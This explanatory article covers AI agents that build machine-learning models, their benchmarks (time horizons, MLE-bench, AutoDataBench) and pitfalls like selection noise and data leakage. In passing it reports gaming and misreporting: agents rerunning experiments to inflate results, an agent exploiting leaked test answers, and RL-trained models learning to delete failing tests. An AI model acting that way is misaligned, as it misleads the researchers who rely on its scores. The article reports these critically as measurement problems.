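# AI agents that build machine-learning models, and whether they speed up AI development itself

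## The steps of building a model, and the agents that carry them out

AI agents that build machine-learning models are language models that can use a computer. They write the code that trains another model, run it, and correct it when it fails. Businesses use them for ordinary prediction problems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers of leading language models use them in their own research, so AI now does part of the work of building its successors. Researchers disagree about how much this speeds up AI progress, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what the work involves.

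### An ordinary model, from data to service

Suppose a retailer wants to know which customers are about to stop buying. Its records hold one row per customer, with columns such as the days since the last order and the number of complaints. For past customers the retailer also knows the answer, namely whether they bought anything in the following three months. A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers (parameters) that turns such a row into a prediction. Logistic regression, one of the simplest, gives the probability that a customer leaves as

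p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here the x's are the columns, and b and the w's are the parameters. Training means finding parameters that bring the predicted probabilities close to what happened. The computer starts from arbitrary values, measures the error over the past customers, shifts each parameter in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats.

The team then evaluates the model on held-out data, meaning customers whose records were not used in training, because a model can memorise the customers it has seen and still be useless on new ones. Inference is the use of the finished model to compute a probability from a customer's current row of data. Deployment puts the model into service, perhaps as a nightly job that scores every customer and sends the marketing department a list of the thousand riskiest. Somebody then has to monitor the model, because shopping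 habits change and a model fitted to last year's customers becomes less accurate.

The retailer also has complaint emails, which do not fit neatly into a table. Training a language model from scratch would be far too expensive for a shop, so the team takes one that another company has trained on a vast amount of general text. They train it a little further on a few thousand of the complaint emails, each labelled with whether the customer who sent it left. The large first training run is called pretraining, and the training that comes after it is called post-training.

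### What a frontier laboratory does differently

A frontier language model, one of the most capable of its time, goes through the same steps. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text. Post-training then makes it more useful and better behaved, partly through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a good score, such as writing code that passes its tests. The retailer's table model trains on a laptop in minutes, while a frontier run can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Every researcher with an idea to test also needs a share of the same compute, the laboratory's processing capacity.

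The retailer can mostly apply known methods, but a laboratory also has to find out which methods work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company does this. Researchers think of an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge what works into a core training run. A problem at any of these steps can delay all the others.

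Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has tried to list this work task by task in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The list is modeled on O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations and their tasks. O\*NET's own entries for computer scientists are too vague to use for tracking. The paper divides the research cycle into six phases rather than sorting tasks by stage of training, partly because a task like writing experiment code recurs at every stage. OpenAI has since sorted its own agents' work by the same scheme, and the descriptions below follow OpenAI's.

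| Phase | What it covers | One task |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where resources go | Choosing whether to scale up a post-training recipe |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Specifying an experiment that compares two mixtures of training data |
| Build | Code and datasets | Writing the code for that experiment |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Watching a training run and restoring it when something goes wrong |
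| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployments, outside research | Checking whether a better score is more than chance |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Writing a memo on the main results |

The retailer's project goes through all six phases, though deciding and designing might take an afternoon. At a laboratory, those two phases require some of the scarcest skills. The researchers in Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) already expected engineering to be easier to automate than generating ideas.

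Under the six headings, Epoch lists more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A 2 means AI assists while a person directs the work and reviews everything. A 3 means AI does large chunks of the task under close direction. A 4 means AI "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the result. A 5 means AI works with little or no human involvement. Epoch concedes that its ratings are subjective and that future systems might make progress in ways very different from human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

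### One turn of the loop

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can write code, run it, read the result and continue. The program around the model, called the scaffold, passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output.

In the retailer's problem, the agent's task is to predict which customers will leave, using the files in a folder. It lists the files, then writes a short program that loads the customer table and fits a logistic regression. The scaffold runs the program, which crashes because some order dates put the day first and others the month. The model receives the error message as more text. The agent rewrites the line that handles dates and runs the program again. This time the program finishes and prints the regression's score on customers set aside for testing, which completes one turn. The next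 turn may start from that score instead of an error. For example, the agent might add a column for whether a customer's orders are becoming less frequent, retrain the regression, and keep the column if the score improves.

*MLZero* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2025) divides the loop among nine specialised agents. Some inspect the raw files and choose a suitable machine-learning library. A coder writes the program, and an executer runs it and examines the logs. If the program fails, an error analyser summarises the problem and suggests a fix, which the coder uses in its next attempt along with relevant passages from the library's tutorials. The loop ends when a program runs successfully or the attempts run out. On 21 contests from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best model, MLZero had an 86% success rate at producing a working model without human help, but it earned medals in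 only eight contests.

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, was a forerunner of this kind of automation. An AutoML program searches a set of options that people have defined in advance. For the retailer, an engineer might supply a clean table, choose a type of model built from decision trees, and allow nine values for the depth of the trees and five for the speed of learning. The program then trains all 45 combinations and keeps the one that does best on data set aside for the comparison. More ambitious versions searched over neural network architectures or ways of combining columns. According to Fang and colleagues, conventional systems needed a predefined workflow or a lot of manual tuning by experts, and struggled when the data came in mixed forms.

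If the best clue that a customer will leave is in the complaint emails, searching the 45 settings won't find it. An agent can read the emails because it writes the program itself. But the larger space of possible programs also contains many more bad ones, including some that run without errors and get a high score for the wrong reason. Some agents are still limited by the human-written libraries they rely on. MLZero builds its models by calling such libraries, and the MLZero paper reports that many of the Kaggle tasks fell outside what they could handle.

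### The time horizon

The most widely quoted measure of how large a task an agent can complete is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, though for some tasks it uses estimates. It then gives the agent six independent attempts at each task and fits a curve of the same form as the retailer's, with z = α − β log t, where t is the human time. The 50% horizon is the t at which z equals zero, and the 80% horizon is the shorter t at which z is about 1.39.

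An agent's time horizon is based on how long tasks take a person, though people often mistake it for how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. The person used for comparison is someone with little context, such as a new hire, and the tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. On tasks that take a person roughly two hours, close to its horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

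OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes in the original paper, and GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, was estimated at about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that the human times for those are more often guesses. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite, so a higher value shows that a model has exceeded the range the suite can measure, but gives little indication of by how much.

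Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they take a lot of specialist time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours. In November 2026 METR published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that required judgment.

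The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. The original paper found that horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024, and Newsroom America reports a doubling time of four months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis including the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take 2 minutes, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

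An agent's horizon may be much shorter in a laboratory's everyday work than on a benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the two. At 80% success, he puts the everyday horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI (after his own adjustments), against four hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's chart. Some gap was to be expected, because task length is measured by how long a person takes, and an expert who knows the project may need as little as a tenth of the time an outsider needs. Naam argues that the gap is larger than this difference explains. The figures he compares come from different tasks and different ways of judging success, so the exact size of the gap is doubtful, but the comparison is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job a researcher can hand over.

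### Four quantities that people confuse

A time horizon measures ability on a test. Claims that AI is speeding up its own development involve four other quantities, and people often cite a large value of one as evidence for another.

Automation share is the fraction of a body of work that AI does, under a stated definition. Uplift is a person's or team's output with AI divided by their output without it. If coding takes 30% of the time on the retailer's project and agents do all of it instantly, the automation share of coding is 100%, but the project still takes 70% of its former time, so the uplift is about 1.4.

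Acceleration is the factor by which AI capabilities advance faster than in an earlier reference period. It can be far smaller than the speed-up people report in their own work. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff said the latest model sped them up by as much as 12 times. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the capabilities of the company's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR gave the polls very little weight because staff had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

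Self-sustaining growth requires more than acceleration. A laboratory that doubles its pace once and stays there has accelerated, but for the growth to sustain itself, each better model would have to speed up work on the next one enough to make up for improvements becoming harder to find. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, though OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applies the term more loosely to any process by which AI speeds up the development of later AI.

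## Training a model as a search over programs

An agent working on the retailer's model can write dozens of training scripts in a day. It scores each one on validation data, the records of past customers it keeps out of training to compare scripts, and then chooses which script to change next. In effect, it is searching through possible programs. AIDE, a system by Zhengyao Jiang and colleagues, organised this search as a tree, and many later systems do the same.

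### AIDE's loop

In AIDE, each candidate is a complete Python script that loads the data, trains a model, scores it and writes out predictions. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) describes the three ways AIDE produces a new script. The language model can draft one from scratch, starting with a plan of a few sentences. It can debug a script that crashed, using the error message. Or it can improve a working script by making exactly one measurable change, such as adding a column. Requests to draft or improve include a running summary of earlier designs and their scores, which serves as the agent's memory.

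```
repeat until time runs out:
    if there are fewer than n drafts:
        new = draft(task, memory)
    else if some script still crashes:
        new = debug(that script, its error message)
    else:
        new = improve(script with best validation score, memory)
    run new; record its validation score or its error
    add the result to memory
submit the script with the best validation score
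```

Suppose AIDE begins with three drafts for the retailer. The logistic regression scores 79%, a model built from decision trees scores 80%, and a neural network crashes. AIDE repairs the network, which then scores 79.5%, and next works on improving the decision-tree model because it has the highest score. The scores come from cross-validation. The script divides the past customers into five parts, trains the model five times, each time leaving out a different part to test it on, and averages the five results.

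Always extending the best script so far is called greedy search. It spends no time on weak candidates, but it can get stuck. The neural network might have overtaken the decision trees after two more changes, but AIDE would not make those changes as long as the trees stayed half a point ahead.

### Better edits or a better search

Toledo and colleagues, most of them at Meta, wanted to know how much of an agent's success comes from how it edits scripts and how much from how it chooses which script to edit. They call the edits "operators" and the selection rule a "search policy". They built agents in which they could change one and keep the other fixed.

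Besides greedy search they tried two older methods. Monte Carlo tree search gives a bonus to scripts that the agent has rarely worked on. In its usual form, it picks the script with the highest value of

average score + c √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of times the search has visited this script, N is the number of visits to its parent, and c sets how much the agent explores. Evolutionary search keeps a population of scripts, picks parents at random with a preference for high scores, and either changes one parent or combines two. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, give a typical rule for picking a parent. With ten scripts and the rule's temperature at 1, the best script has an 18% chance of becoming the parent and the worst has a 2% chance.

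With AIDE's original operators, the more advanced policies hardly helped. Hambardzumyan and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Toledo's, say the improvement over greedy search was not statistically significant, though they add that noise in the scores confounds the result. Toledo's team then rewrote the operators. When the agent improved a script, it saw only the earlier changes to that script, which encouraged it to try something different. When it debugged a script, it saw every previous attempt to fix it, so that it would stop undoing and redoing the same fix. The team also prompted the agent for simple ideas first and more elaborate ones later.

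With the new operators, the choice of policy began to matter. The best combination increased the share of attempts that earned a medal from 39.6% to 47.7% on 22 of the easier Kaggle contests. But the team had already gained 10.7 percentage points over AIDE's published result by running AIDE in their own software, on a much more powerful GPU than the benchmark recommends. Comparing agents that ran on different equipment therefore reveals little about which has the better search.

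### A strong model needs less scaffolding

Each of AIDE's operators is a single request to a language model, so the model can't look at the data or run any code before it returns the script. Much of the scaffold exists to make up for this. Newer models can work directly with a computer's files and command line.

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, tested how much of the scaffold is still useful. They held the language model, hardware and time constant and added components one at a time. Letting the model read files and execute code had by far the largest effect. Once it could do this, they compared four search policies: always extending the latest script, greedy search, search with an exploration bonus, and starting afresh every time. The choice of policy made no significant difference over 24 hours. The widest gap between any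 two policies was 2.7 percentile points on the human leaderboard, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 6.6.

They then removed the outer search. Their minimal agent, Malena, runs as one long session in which the model chooses what to try, and the scaffold does little more than prompt it to continue when it stops early. With GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, Malena won medals in 62.5% of attempts on 30 Kaggle contests. The best of the elaborate open-source scaffolds they tested won medals in 47.1% with the same model. Across the strong models, no scaffold did significantly better than Malena. With Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, one older-style scaffold had a higher average than Malena, though the confidence intervals overlapped.

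Adding agents didn't help either. On 14 of the harder contests, Malena alone earned medals in 55.7% of attempts, while three copies that could message each other earned them in 33.3%. Malena uses more tokens because the model rereads its whole history at every turn. By the paper's estimate, the language model costs $12 per run, compared with $2 for one rival system, but renting the GPU for a day costs $24 to $85 in either case.

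Brilliantov and colleagues designed Malena themselves and acknowledge that they may have tuned it more carefully than its rivals, although they also fixed bugs in the rival systems. Their result fits well with *AIRA2*, which replaced AIDE's fixed operators with agents that can run commands and debug as they go. *AIRA2* keeps an evolutionary search on top and runs eight GPUs in parallel, which the team found useful. Together, the two papers suggest that an agent gains most from being able to run code and from a better model, while a parallel search can still help someone with GPUs to spare.

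### Why the winning score is too high

However the agent searches, it ends by submitting the script with the best validation score, and that score is usually too high. Take an agent with a budget of 24 hours that trains one script at a time, at 30 minutes each. It gets through 48 candidates. (On heavy tasks Hambardzumyan and colleagues put the number at between one and 20 a day.)

Suppose that all 48 scripts are equally good and would predict correctly for 80% of customers in the long run. The agent scores each on 6,400 validation customers, so the standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 6,400) = 0.005, or half a percentage point. Some scripts will score above 80% by luck and others below. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of the 48 scores will be on average 2.23 standard errors, or about 1.1 percentage points, above the true value. The agent then submits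 a script that scored about 81.1%, although its true accuracy is 80%, the same as the other 47.

The retailer can expose the error by testing the winning script on held-out customers, whose data wasn't used to choose it. The script's expected accuracy on them is 80%, so the extra 1.1 points disappear. The held-out score is also noisy, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. If the agent then uses this score to pick a different script, the held-out customers become validation data and the error returns.

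In practice the error in this example would probably be smaller. All the scripts are scored on the same validation customers, so an unusually easy group raises every score together. If the correlation between the scores' errors is 0.75, the winner's advantage falls by half, to about 0.6 points. But real scripts also differ in quality, so noise can hide the best script as well as inflate the winner's score. If one script is truly half a point better than the other 47 and the errors are independent, it ranks first on validation only about 13% of the time. A greedy agent would usually spend its next hours improving a worse script that scored higher by luck.

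Toledo and colleagues found that choosing the final script by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised their agents' share of Kaggle attempts that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. No real agent could recover all of that gap, because choosing by test score also favors scripts that scored well on the test by luck. The team called the gap overfitting, meaning that the search had adapted to peculiarities of the validation data. But after further experiments, Hambardzumyan and colleagues concluded that noisy evaluation was the main cause.

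*AIRA2* addresses this by dividing the labelled data once and keeping the division fixed. The agent trains on 80%. A separate program scores each script on another 10%, whose answers the agent can't see, and those scores guide the search. The last 10% is used only to choose the final script. The agent can't train on a fifth of the labelled data, but a bug in its own code can no longer make it report a false score. Malena had a smaller gap than the other methods Brilliantov and colleagues tried (1.9 percentile points, compared with 6.8 for starting afresh every time), perhaps because one long session reuses the same validation code throughout.

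Researchers can make the same mistake when they report results. *FML-bench* (2025), a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, gave each agent three rounds and reported the best test-set result of the three. When rounds differ only by chance, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Agents have also rerun experiments to inflate their results.

### MLE-bench

The best-known test of this kind of work is *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 75 past Kaggle competitions, including ones on taxi fares, photographs of skin and recordings of birds. An agent receives each competition's description and data and usually has 24 hours to submit predictions. It earns a bronze, silver or gold medal if its score would have placed high enough on the human leaderboard. The main measure is the share of competitions in which the agent earns any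 medal.

In 2024 the best agent, AIDE with OpenAI's o1-preview, earned a medal in 16.9% of competitions. The benchmark's repository now lists the same combination at 17.1%. Later entries have done far better:

| Date | Agent and language model | Medals, all 75 contests | Known use of leaked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE, o1-preview | 17.1% | Not marked |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo (Toledo and colleagues), o3 | 31.6% | Not marked |
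| December 2025 | ML-Master 2.0, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 56.4% | Not marked |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 61.3% | Not marked |
| February 2026 | Disarray, four models from three companies | 77.8% | Yes |

Disarray's developers have not released its code. Several competitions accidentally leak their test answers, and the repository marks entries whose developers acknowledge that their agent used these leaks. Disarray's 77.8% is marked, as the last column shows. The highest unmarked result is 61.3%, shared by two agents. Nobody knows how much of Disarray's lead comes from the leaks, so the lead is not reliable evidence of greater skill.

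The leaks arose because Kaggle doesn't publish the answers to its test sets, so Chan's team had to divide the public training data into new training and test sets. Some of the files they copied across contained the answers. In one contest, agents must predict whether a stranger will grant an online request for a free pizza, but one column gives the username of the person who bought it. In another, agents must work out a smartphone's position, but the test folder still contains a log from the reference receiver. The maintainers have postponed the repairs until a second version to avoid invalidating results already on the leaderboard.

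Testing on held-out data does not reveal this kind of error, because the pizza column predicts the outcome just as well for held-out requests as for training requests. A retailer would have the same problem if its table included the date each customer closed their account. A model using that column would do well in tests on past customers but fail in use, because the column is empty for customers who still have accounts.

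Brilliantov and colleagues repaired four of the affected contests before comparing Malena with other systems, which makes its 62.5% result more trustworthy than the marked entries. But that result comes from a selection of 30 contests, so it doesn't belong in the table. On nearly the same 30 contests, without those repairs, *AIRA2* beat an average of 81.5% of the human entries after 24 hours on eight GPUs, and only 83.1% after 72 hours.

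### What a Kaggle medal leaves out

MLE-bench uses public competitions, many of which people have discussed online for years. A language model's training data may include a winning solution, a problem called contamination, so a medal could partly reflect memory. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) tests ten open-weight models on four competitions that began after the models' training data ended. The agents have no internet access, and the benchmark scores their predictions against hidden answers kept outside their workspace.

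One of Pinchuk's contests resembles the retailer's problem. The agent must predict which customers will leave a bank, and the score is the probability that the model ranks a random customer who left above a random customer who stayed. The best median score for any agent was 0.927 with four minutes per attempt, and 0.928 with 20 minutes and somewhat different instructions. So current agents can quickly build a respectable model of this kind without having seen the contest before, although a few did much worse, including one with a median of 0.813.

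An agent's medal is not fully comparable to a human contestant's. The contestants' scores come from Kaggle's original test data and the agent's come from the new division of the data, so its place on the leaderboard is simulated. Some of the contests date from 2013, and an agent today can use methods and pretrained models that didn't exist when the humans competed. A medal in such a contest doesn't mean the agent would beat a present-day expert with the same tools.

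A contest also tests the model on data similar to its training data. Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, set a stricter test with 24 public datasets about bearings, batteries, engines and other equipment. An agent was given data from some machines and had two hours to deliver a working program. For most datasets, the researchers then ran the program on machines the agent had never seen. The score was the share of a simple baseline's error that the program removed, or zero if the program failed or did worse than the baseline.

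OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with an average of 43%, more than twice the score of the best AutoML system. It also did better on average than published methods on three of the four datasets where those were tested. But in nearly one run out of ten, Astra delivered a program that was worse than the baseline, and two runs of the same agent on one dataset could differ by more than 30 points. A medal rate averaged over many contests doesn't show these risks, which matter to a company that runs the agent once and deploys the result.

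Contamination was possible here too. Astra identified 22 of the 24 datasets from their documentation alone, with the names removed. The authors doubt that memory explains its lead, because the methods it could have remembered from the literature were mostly worse than its own designs, and because it beat AutoML by about as much on obscure datasets as on famous ones.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had one agent describe its design in a few hundred words, without code, and another agent build it. When Astra followed a weaker agent's plan, its score fell to the weaker agent's level. A plan that Astra wrote before seeing any values in the data scored only about 1.5 points higher than the weaker agent's, while plans it wrote after working with the data scored 6 to 13 points higher. Astra's advantage therefore came mainly from what it learned by trying things out.

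### From contests to training language models

Kaggle contests resemble the retailer's work more than a frontier laboratory's. A few other tests use tasks closer to a laboratory's, though on a much smaller scale.

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, released in 2026, is the simplest version of the loop. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model on one GPU, measures the result, and repeats. Autoresearch has no standard score for ranking agents, but other researchers have tested similar procedures. In *FML-bench* (2026), a later study with 18 research tasks, a simple greedy agent did nearly as well as the best tree search, and both were well ahead of the other four agents. Greedy search tended to work better when there were many improvements to find, and broader search when there were few. An agent that switched to broader search when it stopped making progress did better than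 all six. These results suggest that search policies matter a little more than Brilliantov and colleagues conclude, though the *FML-bench* researchers claim only initial support for their explanation.

The same loop can edit an agent's code instead of a training script. In either case, it needs a score that rises only when the result has really improved.

*1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026), from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, adapted autoresearch into a benchmark. Seven agents had between 40 and 120 minutes on one GPU to train models for seven tasks, including a small language model. They had no internet access and had to train from scratch on six of the tasks. Each agent started from a basic working script, and its overall score is its average percentage improvement over that script. After 245 runs, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 30%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude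 Opus 4.6 were all within about two points of it, and Qwen 3.6 Plus came last with 19%.

The averages combine very different results. Opus 4.7 doubled the accuracy of the image classifier from 34% to 69%, but reduced the error of a temperature forecast by only 2%. Some of the improvement must have been easy, because most of the starting scripts went through the training data only five times and an agent could improve on them simply by training for longer. On four of the seven tasks, the final score also comes from validation data, so it may include some of the selection error described above.

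Qwen trained the most candidates and had the lowest score. In one run it launched 36 scripts that all ended up with the same basic type of network. Opus 4.7 typically launched five to eight per task and tried several designs before settling on one. Seven agents of unequal ability are too few to show that running fewer experiments helps, but Qwen's run illustrates how an agent can use up its compute without exploring many designs.

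PostTrainBench applies the idea to post-training. The agent receives a pretrained language model and limited compute, and its score depends on how well that model performs after further training. This task is closer to an AI lab's work than predicting taxi fares is. Contamination is also harder to prevent, because an agent that gathers its own training data might include test questions.

Anthropic gives its models the narrower task of speeding up code that trains a small language model. By the company's own measurements, the speed-up over the starting code rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Running time is easier to measure than accuracy on a few thousand customers, so luck is unlikely to explain much of an increase that large. But the speed-up depends heavily on how slow the original code was. Engineers at a frontier laboratory have already spent years optimising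 their main training code, so an agent may not be able to make it 52 times faster.

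## Data preparation and deployment, where success is harder to score

An agent usually gets a score within an hour when it edits a training script, but not when it decides which customers to include in a retailer's data table or how a nightly job should handle a missing date. The effects of these decisions may not appear for months, or may appear only with customers the retailer doesn't have yet. Held-out data often can't show whether a decision was right, because the held-out customers come from the same table and share its faults.

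### From raw records to a training set

Suppose the retailer gathers detailed records only for customers with a loyalty card. The team trains and tests the model only on card holders, so the test score doesn't measure how well the model works for anyone else.

Cleaning means repairing or removing faulty entries, and it can go wrong without any error message. If an agent converts customer numbers such as 00417 into integers, the leading zeros disappear and some orders no longer match the people who placed them. An agent removing duplicates can also miss a customer who has two accounts. If one account is in the training data and the other is in the held-out data, the model is in effect tested on data it was trained on.

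Labelling depends on a definition. The retailer counts a customer as gone after three months without an order, so someone who shops only for Christmas presents is counted as gone every year. The test uses the same labels, so the score can't show that the definition is bad. Chen and colleagues, who ran agents' programs on machines the agents had not seen, found a similar problem in research on aircraft engines. Papers that predict how many flights an engine has left often cap the true number at 125 before they compute the error. With the cap, three of the four published methods that Chen's team reimplemented were off by 14 to 19 flights. When the team built and scored all four on the uncapped numbers, they were off by 31 to 37.

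The team also has to split the data so that the test resembles the model's future use. Researchers using a well-known collection of bearing recordings have cut single recordings into segments and put some in the training data and others in the test data. A model can then score well by recognising the recording. For the retailer, the safest split is by customer and by date, with the most recent months kept for the test.

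When real examples are scarce, an agent can write synthetic ones. A retailer with only 50 complaint emails from customers who left might have a language model write 500 more. If the synthetic emails are all polite, a model trained on them may treat politeness as a sign that a customer will leave.

Frontier labs also build practice environments for reinforcement learning. Each environment has a task, a workspace and an automatic check. For example, a model might have to fix a bug in a program so that the program passes a set of tests. If the model can pass by deleting the failing test, it learns to delete tests, and the lab may only notice after an expensive training run.

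Some data work can be checked immediately, and agents can be very good at it. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) tested models small enough for one consumer GPU on 15 tasks using public transport and city data, and a program checked the files they produced. The best configuration succeeded in 98.7% of attempts. For all but the smallest models in the Qwen family, being able to inspect files and run code raised the success rate by 24 to 65 percentage points over answering in one go.

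### A column filled in too late

Data leakage means that the training data contain information the model won't have when it makes a real prediction. The account-closing date mentioned earlier is an obvious case, but other cases are easier to miss.

The retailer's service team phones people who have bought nothing for three months and records the outcome of each call in a column. Suppose 30% of past customers left, and the team reached 95% of those who left. A decision tree can then use this column alone, predicting that a customer left whenever it has an entry. It is right about 95% of the customers who left and all who stayed, so its accuracy is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 = 98.5%. Its accuracy on the held-out customers is the same, because staff filled in the column for them in the same way.

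When the model goes into service, the team hasn't phoned any of the current customers, so the column is empty for all of them and the tree gives each one the same 2% risk of leaving. If 30% leave again, the model is still right about 70% of customers, but it identifies none of those who leave. Because every customer has the same score, the marketing department's list of the thousand riskiest is arbitrary.

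To catch this, an agent has to know whether staff fill in each column before or after the prediction is made, and the table alone doesn't contain that information. A jump from 80% to 98.5% is a warning, and so is a model that relies on one column. An agent that also has current customers' rows can check whether a column often filled in for past customers is empty for current ones. The full remedy is to pick a past date for each customer, rebuild the row from records that existed on that date, and take the label from the three months that followed. If the database overwrites old values, the agent has to ask someone or drop the column.

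Chen and colleagues found a real case in their own benchmark, in a dataset of faults in buildings' air-handling units. The people who collected the data had introduced the faults in every unit on the same schedule, so the time of day and date were enough to predict a fault. Most of the leading agents used this pattern. Testing on unseen units didn't expose the problem, because those units had followed the same schedule. When the researchers shifted each unit's clock by a random amount and reran the finished programs, scores of up to 86 fell to about 18 or less.

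The task allowed the agents to use the timestamps, so they had broken no rule. Time can also be a legitimate clue, because a building's occupants keep a schedule. Chen and colleagues point out that only knowledge from outside the data can distinguish a pattern in the machine from one in how somebody collected the data.

### Changing only the data

On most benchmarks, an agent can improve its score by changing the data, the model or the training settings, so a good score doesn't show that it handles data well. *AutoDataBench* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the training program fixed and lets the agent change only the training examples. Seven language models each made three attempts at three tasks. In each attempt the agent had 24 hours on one GPU and could train and test on up to 20 versions of its dataset, within a limit on the total amount of data. It could not edit the examples one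 by one, so it had to write code or direct smaller models to do the work.

The repair task uses about 40,000 examples that teach a small model to call software functions. Each example originally paired a user's request with the correct call. The researchers damaged 42% of the examples in ways they didn't disclose to the agents. They deleted arguments, swapped in the wrong function, turned numbers into text, or attached a different request to the call. Each agent had to deliver a training set of at most 16,000 examples.

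For the organisation task, the agent prepares training data for a search model from more than 818,000 pairs, each containing a query and a relevant passage. It decides which pairs to include and finds "hard negatives", passages that look relevant but don't answer the query. If it marked a passage that does answer the query as a negative, the model would learn the opposite of what it should.

The construction task starts from Talkie, a language model trained only on English text published before 1931. The agent writes questions and answers about later events and people, using Wikipedia summaries. One copy of Talkie, the teacher, sees the summary along with the question. Another copy, the student, sees only the question, and training reduces

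Σₜ KL( P_teacher(· | c, q, y₍<t₎) ‖ P_student(· | q, y₍<t₎) )

where c is the summary, q the question and y₍<t₎ the answer up to word fragment t. KL measures how far the student's probabilities for the next fragment are from the teacher's. The student therefore learns to answer as if it had the summary in front of it.

The agents saw their score on one test after each round. The researchers kept a second test hidden and ran it only on the version that scored best on the first. For the construction task, the hidden test covered facts from before 1931, to check whether Talkie had lost knowledge it already had.

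| Task | Test | Without an agent | Human reference | Averages of the seven agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Visible | 70.5 | 81.7 | 80.8 to 82.0 |
| Repair | Hidden | 55.2 | 60.2 | 57.3 to 59.4 |
| Organisation | Visible | 34.4 | 40.6 | 36.2 to 40.5 |
| Organisation | Hidden | 31.1 | 34.8 | 26.2 to 30.2 |
| Construction | Visible | 39.1 | 48.4 | 48.4 to 60.6 |
| Construction | Hidden | 47.8 | 48.6 | 47.2 to 50.4 |

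The scores without an agent come from a random selection of the data, or from Talkie before any further training. On the repair task, the agents undid nearly all of the damage. The human reference for that task is a set selected from the undamaged examples, so its score is close to the best anyone could expect. The small differences among agents mean little, because a score of 81% on 2,000 test examples has a standard error of almost 0.9 points, and each agent's result is the best of about ten rounds, which inflates it slightly.

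The search results are more worrying. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average on the visible test and the lowest on the hidden one. Every agent's average on the hidden test was below the score from randomly chosen data, as were 18 of the 21 individual attempts. The score for random data comes from a single training run, so it is uncertain, but the human reference improved on both tests. The agents probably chose data that suited the visible test's five collections of queries at the expense of other subjects. A retailer could make the same mistake by choosing whatever data raise the score on last year's customers.

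Kimi K3 did best on the construction task, with an average of 60.6. In its best attempt, it switched from up to ten questions per source to five selected questions with paraphrases, and its next score was 61.5, up from 58.9. But the human reference is weak because it relied on keywords and hand-written rules without a language model. An expert with the same tools as the agents might do much better.

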